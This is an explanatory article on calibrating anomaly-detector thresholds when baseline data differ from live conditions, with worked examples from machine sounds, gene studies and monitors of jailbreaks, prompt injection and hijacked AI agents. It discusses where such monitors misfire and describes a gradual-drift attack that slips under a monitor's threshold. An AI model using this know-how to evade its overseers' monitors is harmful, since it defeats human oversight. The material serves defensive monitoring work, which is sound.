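# Choosing reference distributions for anomaly detection when the baseline data come from different conditions

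## What an anomaly flag is compared with

Anomaly detection is the automatic search for cases that differ from a set of cases taken as normal. Banks use it to find fraudulent payments, factories to find machines that are about to fail, and network administrators to find intruders. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) contrasts it with signature detection, where the designer describes bad cases in advance and the system searches for matches. An anomaly detector needs no such description, so it can catch attacks or faults that nobody has seen before. It does need a record of normal behaviour, and it raises alarms by comparing new cases with that record.

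The baseline data often come from conditions other than those in which the detector will work. For example, they may come from a test hall, a tidy public set of prompts, or last year's records. The detector then flags ordinary live cases although nothing is wrong. Choosing a reference distribution means deciding what spread of scores to expect from normal cases, and so which recorded cases should represent normal. That decision affects a detector at two points.

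### From a case to a flag

A detector first gives each case an anomaly score, which is higher when the case looks less normal. For a ten-second sound clip from a pump, one simple score is the distance between that clip and the most similar of several hundred stored clips from healthy pumps. The stored clips are the reference set, the recorded normal cases that the detector compares with a new case to compute its score. The same clip may get a different score if the stored clips are replaced with clips from a different pump.

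Some detectors have no reference set. A perplexity filter, for example, scores a text by how low a probability a language model assigns to its words. When a detector does have a reference set, the choice of set can greatly affect what it catches. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) studied detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a chatbot produce what it would normally refuse. One detector, MTK, compares each prompt with 1,600 stored prompts, half of them harmless and half malicious. When the researchers redrew only the stored prompts, keeping the test prompts fixed, the share of one attack family that MTK caught on the model Mistral ranged from none to all across draws. This is an extreme case, and the researchers do not claim that the choice of stored prompts always matters more than chance variation in the test prompts.

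A score alone decides nothing. Whether 4.3 is high depends on how high normal cases usually score, and to find that out the operator scores a further batch of normal cases, the calibration set. (Baseline data is the common name for all the recorded normal cases, whichever of the two jobs they do.) The operator then picks a nominal false-alarm rate, α, which is the share of normal cases the threshold is meant to flag. The threshold τ goes at the (1 − α) quantile of the calibration scores, the value that a share 1 − α of them do not exceed:

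τ = the (1 − α) quantile of s(x; R) over all x in C; flag a live case x if s(x; R) > τ

Here s(x; R) is the score of case x given reference set R, and C is the calibration set. Changing C affects only the threshold, while changing R affects the scores of both live and calibration cases, and therefore the threshold too.

*Confidently Wrong* (2026) applies the rule to three published detectors of prompt injection (instructions planted in text that a model reads). It sets the threshold at the 0.99 quantile of scores on harmless inputs, for a nominal false-alarm rate of 1%. The calculation uses no anomalies, so an operator who has no examples of them can still set the threshold. As *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) points out, this also means that the threshold fixes the false-alarm rate on normal traffic regardless of how common misuse is. In practice, α tends to depend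 on how many alarms people have time to review.

### Twenty scores worked through

Suppose the calibration set has 20 cases, with these scores in order:

0.8, 1.1, 1.3, 1.4, 1.6, 1.7, 1.9, 2.0, 2.2, 2.3, 2.5, 2.6, 2.8, 3.0, 3.1, 3.4, 3.7, 4.1, 4.6, 5.9

The operator wants α = 0.10. A threshold of 4.1, the 18th of the 20 scores, is slightly too low for this, even though only two scores, or 10%, are above it. A new normal case is a 21st draw from the same source, so it is equally likely to take any of the 21 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds 4.1 if it ranks in the top three, which has a chance of 3 in 21, or 14%.

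*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2022) gives the standard correction, which is to multiply n + 1 by 1 − α, round up, and use the calibration score at that rank, counting from the lowest. With 20 calibration scores and α = 0.1, 21 × 0.9 is 18.9, which rounds up to 19, and the 19th score is 4.6. A new normal case exceeds 4.6 only if it ranks in the top two of the 21 scores. The chance of that is 2 in 21, or about 9.5%, which is within the 10% budget.

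The conformal p-value expresses the same comparison case by case. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, define it for a new case as

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as large as the new score) / (n + 1)

A case that scores 5.0 has one calibration score at or above it, so p = 2/21 = 0.095, where the extra 1 in the numerator and denominator counts the new case itself. At α = 0.10, this case raises an alarm. A case at 4.3 has two calibration scores at or above it, so p = 3/21 = 0.143 and it raises no alarm, though the uncorrected threshold would have flagged it. A case at 2.4 has ten at or above it, so p = 11/21 = 0.52, which puts it near the middle of the calibration scores. Flagging every case with p ≤ α gives the same alarms as the corrected threshold.

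With the 20 scores listed, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048. At α = 0.05, only a case scoring above 5.9 raises an alarm. At α = 0.01, no case can, because a nominal rate of 1% requires at least 99 calibration cases. A related problem arises when scores can take only a few values. If 3% of normal cases receive the highest score, any threshold that flags anything flags at least that 3%, and *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* notes that such a monitor has no setting for a 1% false-positive budget.

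### Why the baseline and live cases must be interchangeable

The result in that example depends on the new case being equally likely to take any of the 21 places. This holds when the calibration cases and the new normal case are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint probability. Independent draws from a single population are exchangeable. Exchangeability is a slightly weaker condition than that, but in most applications people satisfy it by using independent draws.

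Surprisingly little else is necessary. The scores can have any distribution, and the detector can be bad. A score made of random noise would keep its nominal false-alarm rate perfectly well; it would just catch anomalies no more often than it flagged normal cases. The guarantee belongs to the ranking, and a ranking against cases from elsewhere has no such guarantee. If live normal scores had the same spread as the list but ran 1.0 higher, four in 20 would exceed 4.6 where one in 20 did before. The operator would still have a nominal rate of 10% on paper, but the realised false-alarm rate, the share of normal live cases that the detector does flag, would be about twice that. (Weighted p-values can repair some such mismatches, under further assumptions.)

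Exchangeability can fail even when every case comes from the right conditions. If the engineer uses the same clips for the pump detector's reference set and calibration set, each calibration clip is at distance zero from its own copy in the reference set, so the calibration scores are too low, and so is the threshold. This is why Hennhöfer and colleagues require the scoring rule to be fixed on separate data before calibration starts, and why Tehabsim and colleagues removed from one calibration set every prompt already in MTK's store. Exchangeability can also fail for measurements in sequence, because neighbours in time resemble each other and their order carries information.

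Even where exchangeability holds, the guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets the operator might have drawn. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, object that this offers little assurance to a company that buys one expensive data set and relies on it for every later decision, because that set may be an unlucky draw. The risk is serious for small sets. With 20 calibration cases and the threshold at the 19th, the false-alarm rate averages 9.5%, but a given operator has roughly a 7% chance of a rate above 20%. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest about 1,000 cases for most purposes, which at a nominal 10% typically puts the true rate between 8% and 12%. A larger calibration set reduces this risk, but it does not correct a mismatch between the calibration data and the live population (the normal cases that the detector will meet in use).

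### Why AUROC does not give the alarm rate

Research papers often summarise a detector by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a random anomaly scores higher than a random normal case, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1.0 is a perfect ranking. The AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so an operator can't use it alone to predict how many alarms a given threshold will produce. For example, adding 10 to every score leaves the AUROC unchanged, but a threshold kept at 4.6 would then flag every case.

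The detection rate, the share of true anomalies flagged, is almost as hard to infer from the AUROC. Using the same 20 normal scores and threshold of 4.6, suppose ten anomalies all score 4.4. Each scores higher than 18 of the 20 normal cases, so the AUROC is 0.90, but the detector flags none of them. If nine of the anomalies instead score 7 and the tenth scores 0.5, the detector flags nine with the same AUROC.

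Something close to the first arrangement occurs in practice. Tehabsim and colleagues tested MTK on one family of jailbreaks and measured an AUROC of 0.942 on Llama-2 and 0.918 on Llama-3. With the threshold set for 5% false alarms on real users' prompts, MTK detected 11.4% of the attacks on Llama-2 and 0.2% on Llama-3. The missed attacks on Llama-2 scored just under the threshold. Lowering it enough to raise the realised false-alarm rate from 5.4% to 7.6% increased detection to 100%. The researchers still use AUROC to measure ranking, but ask for detection rates at a stated, low false-alarm rate to be reported with it.

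*Description and Discussion on DCASE 2021 Challenge Task 2* (Kawaguchi, Imoto and colleagues, 2021) reports on a competition to detect faulty machines by their sound. The organisers added a partial AUROC that covers only false-alarm rates up to 10%, the range in which a real system would operate. This measure still involves no fixed threshold, so it cannot show whether a threshold chosen on one set of recordings will work on another.

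### What a few percentage points cost

An increase from 5.4% to 7.6% matters when nearly every case is normal. For example, a service might receive a million requests a day, of which 100 are true anomalies, and use a detector that catches 80% of those anomalies.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms a day | True alarms a day | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 80 | 7.4% |
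| 1% | about 10,000 | 80 | 0.8% |
| 5% | about 50,000 | 80 | 0.16% |

At 1% a reviewer reads about 126 alarms for each real one, and at 5% about 626. A better detection rate hardly helps: catching all 100 anomalies would add 20 true alarms, whereas halving the 1% rate would remove 5,000 false ones. The general formula, with π for the share of cases that are anomalous, is

share of alarms that are true = π × detection rate / (π × detection rate + (1 − π) × false-alarm rate)

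When π is tiny, 1 − π is nearly 1 and the false-alarm rate dominates the denominator. Axelsson made this argument for computer networks, using a hypothetical site with 100,000 logged events and two intrusions a day. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of about one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be true. At one in 1,000, the share falls to about 2%, and he expected that everyone would by then ignore the alarms. He had no experiments on security staff, but studies of operators in power stations and similar plants suggested to him that people stop trusting an alarm system well before that, when around half of its alarms are false.

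Benchmarks tend to hide the effect because they contain far more anomalies than live use does. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) audited eleven evaluations of detectors that read the record of an AI agent's actions for signs of attack or other anomalies. They found that attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test cases. One of their own detectors had an AUROC of 0.879. If 2% of sessions were attacks, it would raise 12.2 false alerts for each true one. At the same threshold, on a test set in which half the sessions were attacks, about 80% of its alerts would be true. When they varied only the proportion of normal sessions that resembled attacks, the share of alerts that were true ranged from 3.9% to 11.7%. A detector's false-alarm rate therefore depends on which normal cases it is measured on.

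Axelsson raised an early suspicion of this kind in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999), the first version of his paper. Discussing an evaluation that seemed to show low false-alarm rates, he remarked that the developers already had training data very similar to the test data. Their systems had never been tested on unfamiliar kinds of normal traffic.

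Kawaguchi and colleagues describe a conveyor that carries a seasonal product. An engineer collects the baseline data by recording its motor in summer, when demand is high and the motor turns at 300 to 400 revolutions a minute. In winter, demand drops and the motor slows to between 100 and 200. The summer recordings don't include the sound of a healthy motor at 100 revolutions a minute, so the detector may flag this unfamiliar sound as a fault. *MIMII DUE* (2021) introduced recordings of five types of industrial machine, each under two sets of conditions, so that researchers could test for this error. The competition drew on those recordings, and its organisers supplied around 1,000 normal clips of each machine section in its original condition and three in the changed one.

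## Deciding what counts as normal

The engineer has to decide whether a slow winter motor is normal, because this can't be determined from recorded sound, however much there is. Winter clips belong in the baseline data if the alarm has to work all year. If the factory shuts the conveyor down in winter, the clips should be left out, since including them would make it harder to notice a failing motor that slows down in summer.

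Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, suggests fixing such decisions in a written contract before anyone looks at test results. Gao's monitors read a language model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text, and some are meant to predict when an AI agent is about to do something unsafe. Four of the contract's eight fields bear directly on the baseline: the event the alarm should catch, the rule for treating two records as the same case, the unit on which an alarm imposes a burden, and the population that supplies the calibration cases. The others include when the monitor takes its reading and how great a burden a wrong alarm imposes. Changing any field changes the claim, and the old results support the new claim only if someone can argue that the change makes no difference.

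### Which live cases the alarm refers to

A false-alarm rate is an average over a population, so it can hide large differences between conditions. Suppose 80% of a year's clips come from summer and 20% from winter. A detector that flags 1% of healthy summer clips and 21% of healthy winter clips has an overall false-alarm rate of 5%. That may be exactly on target, but the crew on duty in January may well switch the detector off because it raises so many false alarms in winter.

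Gao found a small example of this in AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent uses software tools containing planted text meant to hijack it. One monitor was allowed a false-alarm rate of up to 5%, and its actual rate was only 2.7%. But both of its false alarms came from tasks in Slack, the workplace chat program, where the rate was 14.3%. Two alarms are too few to show that Slack tasks are harder to judge, and Gao claims no guarantee for any single group of tasks. Still, someone whose agents work mainly in Slack should ask for the Slack rate.

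An operator can also hold a condition fixed, which means comparing each case only with baseline cases that share it. For detectors on AI systems, the obvious conditions to fix are user group, task, language, length and software version. For instance, a perplexity filter may give ordinary Finnish prompts high scores because its language model was trained on little Finnish. Comparing Finnish prompts only with other Finnish prompts removes most of that problem.

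A condition is worth fixing if it changes the scores of normal cases and the operator knows its value when a case arrives. Fixing a condition does harm when the anomaly can change that condition. For example, a worn bearing may slow a motor down, and a detector that compares slow motors only with other slow motors will treat the slowdown as normal. Each fixed condition also splits the baseline data into smaller groups. Four languages, three user groups and two software versions make 24 combinations, each of which needs its own normal cases and perhaps its own threshold.

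A software update can change what an agent's ordinary transcripts look like, so the operator must also decide whether the threshold applies to one version or to whichever version is running.

### What one alarm is counted on

A monitor may check every step that an AI agent takes, but a reviewer who receives an alarm will often have to read the whole task. In that case the task is the alarm unit, the thing on which one alarm is counted and paid for. A normal task with many checks has many chances to raise a false alarm, and it stays quiet only if every check stays quiet. If each check has a false-alarm rate of p, and the n checks are independent, the chance of that is (1 − p)^n, so

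false-alarm rate per task = 1 − (1 − p)^n

At 5% per check, this gives 22.6% for 5 checks, 40.1% for 10 and 64.2% for 20.

Checks within one task are unlikely to be independent, since they concern the same user and much of the same text. Gao therefore adds limits that hold however the checks are related:

p ≤ false-alarm rate per task ≤ min(1, np)

The rate equals the lower limit when the checks always alarm together, because they then act as a single check. It equals the upper limit when no two checks ever alarm on the same task, because their alarm probabilities then add up.

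| Checks per task, each with a 5% rate | Always alarm together | Independent | Never alarm together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 5% | 22.6% | 25% |
| 10 | 5% | 40.1% | 50% |
| 20 | 5% | 64.2% | 100% |

If a task has 20 checks, each with a 5% rate, the rate per task can be anywhere from 5% to 100%. More data on single checks can't narrow that range.

One remedy is to divide the allowed false-alarm rate by the number of checks. With 5% per task and ten checks, each check gets 0.5%, which is safe under any dependence between checks and close to the 0.51% that independence would allow. If the checks tend to alarm together, however, this threshold is much stricter than necessary, and the monitor misses anomalies it could have caught. Gao instead gives each normal calibration task a single score, the highest of its checks, and sets the threshold from those maxima, which already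 reflect any dependence. But this reduces the number of calibration cases to the number of independent tasks, which on one of Gao's benchmarks was 23, too few to certify even a 10% threshold.

Task length also becomes a condition to watch. Suppose calibration tasks have ten independent checks each and the threshold flags 5% of tasks. Live tasks with 40 checks would be flagged 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5%, of the time, even though each check behaves the same as before.

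Another choice is whether a retry counts as a new task. Gao ran an agent ten times on each AgentDojo case and treated the ten attempts as one unit, which would suit a system that retries. An alarm on any safe attempt counted as a false alarm. Gao later recalculated the results for smaller units, setting a new threshold each time for a 5% budget. A monitor that used only the visible text and task details caught 5 of 14 hijacked cases when the unit was a single attempt, and 2 of 38 when it was ten. Changing the unit also changes which cases count as hijacked, which explains part of the difference. It is still better to choose the unit before seeing the results, because an analyst who chose it afterward could report whichever result looked better.

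The rule for treating two records as the same case matters for a similar reason. In a published data set of requests that a model might refuse, Gao found that 207 of the 969 test requests also appeared in the training data. A threshold tested on repeats may look more reliable than it is. (In this instance the results were much the same on the 762 requests that remained after Gao removed the repeats.)

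A well-chosen unit doesn't guarantee the nominal false-alarm rate. On AgentDojo, with the ten-attempt unit fixed in advance and a false-alarm budget of 10%, three monitors had false-alarm rates between 18.7% and 20.0%. For the monitor at 18.7%, Gao calculates that a rate at least that high would occur less than 0.2% of the time if the calibration and test cases came from the same population. The two sets of cases probably came from different populations, even though they shared a benchmark and an agent.

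### When readings from one machine overlap

Calibrating on single readings may be a mistake even when alarms are counted on single readings. *ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) describes a monitor to protect AI agents that schedule machine maintenance. The main tests use simulated histories of jet engines. A model takes an engine's last 30 operating cycles, called a window, and predicts how many cycles the engine has left. Real remaining life can't rise, and it can't fall by more than one cycle for each cycle the engine runs. The monitor therefore compares each prediction with the last few it accepted for the same engine, and refers the case to a human if they differ by more than a threshold. Data count as normal here if nobody has tampered with them, even though the engines wear out.

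The researchers first set thresholds for a nominal rate of 5% the usual way, by ranking the scores of single untampered windows. They then recalibrated over whole engine histories. The table shows the share of untampered windows that each version referred to a human, across 100 test engines.

| Monitor's memory | Thresholds set per window | Thresholds set over whole histories |
|---|---|---|
| Last 5 accepted predictions | 14.0% | 3.4% |
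| Last 10 accepted predictions | 7.7% | 3.0% |
| Last 30 accepted predictions | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| None (fixed physical range) | 5.8% | 0.4% |

Consecutive windows share 29 of their 30 cycles, so they are far from exchangeable. The memory adds to this dependence. When the monitor rejects a window, it leaves that prediction out of the memory. It then compares the next window with older predictions and is more likely to reject it too, so one rejection can start a run of them. With a memory of five, one engine in ten had about a third or more of its windows flagged. The per-window calibration missed this effect because it computed its scores as though the monitor accepted every window.

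To repair the thresholds, Arunkumar and colleagues run the monitor through each calibration engine's history from start to finish, exactly as it would run live, and record the share L of windows that it flags. They multiply all the thresholds by a common factor, at least 1, and choose the smallest factor for which

(L₁ + L₂ + … + L_m + 1) / (m + 1) ≤ 5%

where m is the number of calibration engines. The extra 1 stands for the next engine, about which the formula assumes the worst, namely that the monitor flags every window. (A wider threshold can occasionally produce more alarms, because it changes what enters the memory. So for each engine they use the largest share found at that factor or any greater one.) With 50 calibration engines, the average share has to be about 3.1% or less, which explains why the repaired monitors land near 3% and not 5%. With a memory of 30 the original thresholds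 already passed, so the factor was 1 and nothing changed.

If whole engine histories are exchangeable, the expected share of flagged windows on a new engine is at most 5%. This guarantee requires no assumption about how windows from the same engine depend on each other, but at the 5% rate it requires at least 19 calibration engines. It applies to the average over engines, so individual engines can exceed 5%. After the repair, the monitor with a memory of five still flagged 8.4% or more of the windows on one engine in ten. The 5% limit also applies to windows, not engines. Each test engine had about 100 windows, so flagging even 2.7% of them produces nearly three referrals per engine. An operator who pays for each engine inspected would need a different target.

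The same researchers also simulated fleets of machines, where the choice of live population had a large effect. With thresholds set per window, the monitor flagged an average of 4.6% of windows when each record stopped at a random point in the machine's life, and 9.8% when the records ran until the machine failed. Calibrating over whole histories reduced the 9.8% to 3.3%, but it increased the share of healthy windows on which an attacker could trigger needless maintenance without raising an alarm from 7.6% to 12.3%.

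### Taking the reference distribution from theory or from the live data

Recorded normal cases are one source for the reference distribution. An operator can also derive it from theory, which statisticians call a theoretical null, or estimate it from the bulk of the data under test, which they call an empirical null. (Their word for a case in which nothing unusual is going on is "null".)

The familiar rule of flagging anything more than three standard deviations from the mean uses a theoretical null. An engineer rescales the scores so that baseline cases have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, assumes that normal cases follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, and flags scores above 3 or below −3. If the assumption holds, the rule flags about 27 in 10,000 normal cases. If normal live scores have a standard deviation of 1.5, the cut-offs are only two standard deviations from the mean, and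 the rule flags about 455 in 10,000. If the standard deviation is 0.75, the rule flags fewer than one in 10,000, but it misses a case at 2.5, which is more than three standard deviations from the mean.

Efron (2007), in *Size, Power and False Discovery Rates*, argues that anyone who tests thousands of cases at once can check the theoretical null against the data, and should replace it if it doesn't fit. His main example is a study of 7,680 genes in four HIV-positive patients and four HIV-negative subjects. Each gene's z-value measures how much its activity differs between the two groups. Under the theoretical null, the z-values of unaffected genes have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Most genes should be unaffected, so the central peak of the histogram of z-values should match. The peak was too narrow, and the fitted null had mean −0.11 and standard deviation 0.75.

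To see how much this matters, one needs Efron's rule for reporting a gene. He estimates the chance that a gene with value z is unaffected, which he calls the local false discovery rate:

fdr(z) = p₀ f₀(z) / f(z)

Here p₀ is the share of genes that are unaffected, f₀ is the density of z-values among those genes, and f is the density among all genes. The histogram gives a direct estimate of f, but f₀ has to come from theory or from a fit. Efron reports genes whose fdr is at most 0.2. Of the 151 genes that qualified with the empirical null, only 20 also qualified with the theoretical null. The other 131 included all of the 151 that had negative z-values.

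Jin and Cai's *Estimating the Null and the Proportion of non-Null Effects* uses breast cancer data from Efron's earlier work, which show the opposite error. The fitted standard deviation was 1.58, so a cut-off of 3 would flag nearly 6% of unaffected genes. But in a prostate cancer study with 102 subjects and 6,033 genes, Efron found that the central peak followed the theoretical curve closely.

Efron lists four reasons why a theoretical null can fail. The measurements may not follow a normal distribution, and eight subjects are too few for averaging to correct this. Subjects may differ in ways that nobody recorded, which tends to widen the spread. Samples from different subjects may be correlated, as alternate samples in the HIV study seemed to be, and that pattern would narrow the spread. Correlation between genes can widen or narrow it. A common safeguard is to shuffle the samples between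 the two groups many times and measure the resulting spread, but this addresses only the first problem. For the HIV data, shuffling produced a standard deviation of 0.99, which gave no sign of a problem. Unrecorded differences are probably the most relevant of the four for anomaly detectors, because live users and machines vary in ways that clean baseline data do not.

Efron's fitting method depends on what he calls the zero assumption, that the central peak consists mainly of normal cases. The logarithm of a Gaussian density is a parabola whose z² coefficient is −1/(2σ²), where σ is the standard deviation. He therefore fits a parabola to the logarithm of the smoothed histogram near its centre and calculates σ from that coefficient. For the HIV data the coefficient was about −0.88, compared with the theoretical value of −0.5. When he forced the theoretical curve onto the same peak, it implied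 that 118% of the genes were unaffected.

Fitting the reference distribution to the live cases is attractive for an operator whose baseline data came from the wrong conditions. But it changes the meaning of "normal" to "like most of this batch". If a bad delivery of lubricant makes every motor in a factory whine, the fitted null shifts to match the whining motors and the detector raises no alarm. An operator who needs to detect plant-wide faults also needs a fixed reference.

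### When the empirical null fails

The fit goes wrong if anomalies are common, because they then help to shape the central peak. Efron finds little bias in the fitted mean and standard deviation as long as at least 90% of cases are normal. The batch also needs at least several hundred cases, so a detector that judges each request on arrival would have to fit the null to a window of recent traffic. Fitting the null also makes the estimated local false discovery rate noisier. Efron simulated batches of 1,500 cases, a tenth of them anomalies. At z = 3, the standard error of the rate was about 8% of its value with the theoretical null and 25% with the empirical one, so an estimate of 0.20 from the empirical null would have a standard error of 0.05. He still prefers the empirical null where the theoretical one is plainly wrong, as in the HIV study.

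In security, an attacker may also supply part of the data. The jet-engine monitor doesn't fit an empirical null, but it is exposed to this risk because it judges each engine by recent live data. Arunkumar and colleagues simulated an attacker who shifts the predictions gradually and keeps every step under the threshold, so each step is accepted into the memory and becomes part of the reference. This attacker could trigger needless maintenance on 63.8% of healthy windows, even with the memory of 30.

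Later theory gives a clearer idea of how many anomalies are too many. *False discovery rate control with unknown null distribution* (Roquain and Verzelen, 2019) compares an analyst who must estimate the mean and standard deviation of the normal cases (an "empirical null") with an "oracle" that knows them. Both try to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of flags that are false. Roquain and Verzelen prove that, for large batches, the analyst can match the oracle's error control and detection only if the number of anomalies is of smaller order than n/log(n), where n is the number of cases. For 10,000 cases, n/log(n) is about 1,090 (11%), and for a million it is about 72,000 (7%), but these figures are only a rough guide because the theorem concerns growth rates and doesn't fix a constant. Roquain and Verzelen also question the blind use of empirical nulls when around 10% of cases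 are anomalies.

The theorem allows for the worst possible arrangement of anomalies, and real ones may be easier to handle. In one simulated example from the same paper, 150 of 1,000 cases were anomalies, and an estimated null still came close to the oracle. Roquain and Verzelen therefore offer a check for individual data sets. The analyst finds a range of null distributions compatible with the data and repeats the flagging with each. If the list of flagged cases hardly changes, the choice of null isn't a concern.

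Jin and Cai show what an analyst can gain by assuming more about the anomalies. They note that Efron's estimates generally don't converge on the truth when anomalies remain a fixed share of a growing batch. Their alternative uses the characteristic function φ(t), the average of e^(itX) over all scores X, where i is the square root of −1. For normal cases alone its size is exp(−σ²t²/2), so

σ² = −|φ(t)|′ / (t |φ(t)|)

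where the prime means the derivative with respect to t. Scores that are more spread out fade faster as t grows, so at large t what remains comes mostly from the normal cases. At very large t there is only sampling noise, and the method has to stop before that. The estimate of σ converges if fewer than half the cases are anomalies, the normal cases follow a normal distribution, and the anomalies vary at least as much as they do. (Jin and Cai also need a bound on how extreme the anomalies are.) Estimating the mean takes somewhat stronger conditions. This doesn't contradict Roquain and Verzelen, who allow anomalies of any kind and require good flagging decisions, not just good estimates.

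All these methods assume a normal distribution in the centre and, in most uses, extend it to the tails, where the threshold is. Tian, Zhao and Sun (2025), in *Conformalized Multiple Testing under Unknown Null Distribution with Symmetric Errors*, object that real tails are often heavier. They fitted a null with a standard deviation of 1.33 to gene data from 20 insulin-sensitive people, but the method they propose doesn't fit a null. It needs repeated measurements of each case, which it splits at random into two halves. It uses the sum of the two half-averages as the test value and their difference as a calibration value. If a case has no real effect and its errors are symmetric around zero, the sum and the difference have the same distribution. A real effect adds up in the sum but cancels in the difference, so half-averages of 5.2 and 4.8 give a sum of 10.0 and a difference of 0.4.

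The comparison for each case thus comes from that case's own data, and the method limits the false discovery rate without assuming a normal distribution. It would suit a motor that an engineer can record several times, but not a prompt that yields a single score. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't solve every problem Efron raised. If dependence between cases shifts the mean of the normal ones, the shift cancels in the differences but remains in the sums, so normal cases can still look anomalous.

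## Why a threshold from one setting misfires in another

Once an operator has fixed a threshold, the realised false-alarm rate depends only on how many normal live cases score above it. Let F_P(x) be the share of normal baseline cases that score x or less, and let F_Q(x) be the same share in the live population. If the calibration set is large enough to ignore the luck of the draw, the threshold τ is the score at which F_P(τ) = 1 − α. So

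realised false-alarm rate = 1 − F_Q(τ) = 1 − F_Q(F_P⁻¹(1 − α))

where F_P⁻¹ converts a share back into the corresponding score. When the two populations have the same scores, this reduces to α.

The formula depends on the cases only through their scores. Correia and Louizos (2025), in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, make the same point about distribution shift, which is any difference between the baseline and live populations. Whatever its cause, the shift affects the guarantee only through the scores. Two sets of prompts can therefore look very different and still share a threshold, provided the detector scores their normal cases alike. A difference too small for a person to notice can also make a threshold inaccurate if the detector is sensitive to it. The formula uses the live score distribution only at τ. If the two populations match everywhere except in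 the top 1% of scores, a threshold set for 1% false alarms works as intended, but one set for 0.1% can still be badly wrong.

### Live scores that run slightly higher

Suppose scores for non-anomalous baseline cases follow a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1), and live scores follow the same distribution shifted by δ. The realised rate at threshold τ is then 1 − Φ(τ − δ), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. A shift of half a standard deviation is modest, since a random live case would outscore a random baseline case only 64% of the time. The table shows the effect of this shift, and the effect of keeping the mean at 0 but making the standard deviation of live scores 20% larger.

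| Nominal rate | Threshold | Realised rate, mean 0.5 higher | Realised rate, spread 20% wider |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.645 | 12.6% (2.5 times nominal) | 8.5% (1.7 times) |
| 1% | 2.326 | 3.4% (3.4 times) | 2.6% (2.6 times) |
| 0.1% | 3.090 | 0.48% (4.8 times) | 0.50% (5.0 times) |
| 0.01% | 3.719 | 0.064% (6.4 times) | 0.097% (9.7 times) |

A stricter threshold still reduces false alarms, but by less than the operator expects. Lowering the target false alarm rate from 5% to 0.1% should cut false alarms by a factor of 50, but with the higher mean it cuts them by a factor of about 26. The wider spread adds fewer false alarms than the higher mean does at a 5% target, but more at 0.01%. An operator who compared only average scores would not notice the wider spread.

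When the live mean is higher by δ, the ratio of live to baseline density at score x is exp(δx − δ²/2), which increases with x. For δ = 0.5, the ratio is about 2.0 at the 5% threshold and 4.1 at the 0.1% threshold. The inflation factor is the average of this ratio over baseline cases above the threshold, so it rises as the threshold does.

How much a shift in scores raises the false-alarm rate at high thresholds depends on the shape of the tail. If the share of baseline cases above x were e^(−x), which has a standard deviation of 1, adding 0.5 to every live score would multiply the false-alarm rate by e^0.5, or 1.65, at any threshold above 0.5. With heavier tails, the factor would shrink towards 1 as the threshold rose. A wider spread in the live scores would remain a problem in the exponential case, because it would inflate the false-alarm rate more at higher thresholds.

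### The same kinds of case in a different mix

The false-alarm rate can also change when no kind of case has changed at all. Suppose a detector flags 0.5% of normal chat requests and 10% of normal coding requests. If w is the share of coding requests, then

overall false-alarm rate = (1 − w) × 0.5% + w × 10%

An operator who calibrates on a mix of 95% chat and 5% coding requests gets a false alarm rate of 0.975%, close enough to a 1% budget. If the live service receives equal numbers of each, the rate rises to 5.25%. Neither chat nor coding users see a difference, because the rate for each type of request is unchanged, and the detector was already flagging one in ten coding requests. The overall rate rises because coding requests now make up half of the traffic, and their share of the false alarms grows from about half to 95%.

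*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) describes how calibration data can cause the same error. When a low-scoring group is over-represented in the calibration data, the threshold is too low for a live population with more of the high-scoring group.

Statisticians call this covariate shift. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, define it as a change in how often each kind of input occurs, while the outcome for a given input keeps the same distribution. They demonstrated it with 1,503 measurements of the noise made by airfoils (wing sections). They fitted a model to predict the noise and put an interval around each prediction that should contain the true value 90% of the time. A miss corresponds to a false alarm, because the score is the size of the prediction error and a miss means that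 an ordinary case scored above the threshold. Misses averaged 9.8% on test data with the original mix. When the researchers resampled the same test data to favour low sound frequencies, among other features, misses rose to 17.8%. (Reweighting the calibration cases to match the new mix brought them back to about 9%.)

If only the proportions of chat and coding change, the overall rate stays between 0.5% and 10%. These limits don't apply when the new setting includes a kind of request missing from the baseline data, because nobody has measured the rate for that kind.

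### A limit that holds for any mismatch

These calculations require some knowledge of the live scores. A more general result needs only a measure of how far apart the two populations are, called the total variation distance. *Strategic Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the standard definition:

TV(P, Q) = the largest value of |P(A) − Q(A)| over all events A

P(A) and Q(A) are the probabilities of event A in the baseline and live populations. The distance is 0 if the populations are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all.

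The result is that the realised false-alarm rate is at most the nominal rate plus this distance. To prove it, let A be the event that a normal case scores above τ. Then

Q(A) = P(A) + [Q(A) − P(A)] ≤ P(A) + TV(P, Q) ≤ α + TV(P, Q)

The first inequality holds because the distance is at least the difference for any event, including A. The second holds because the operator chose τ so that P(A) is at most α. With a finite calibration set, τ varies from draw to draw and P(A) is at most α only on average, but the first inequality holds for every value of τ, so the result also holds on average. Correia and Louizos give essentially this argument.

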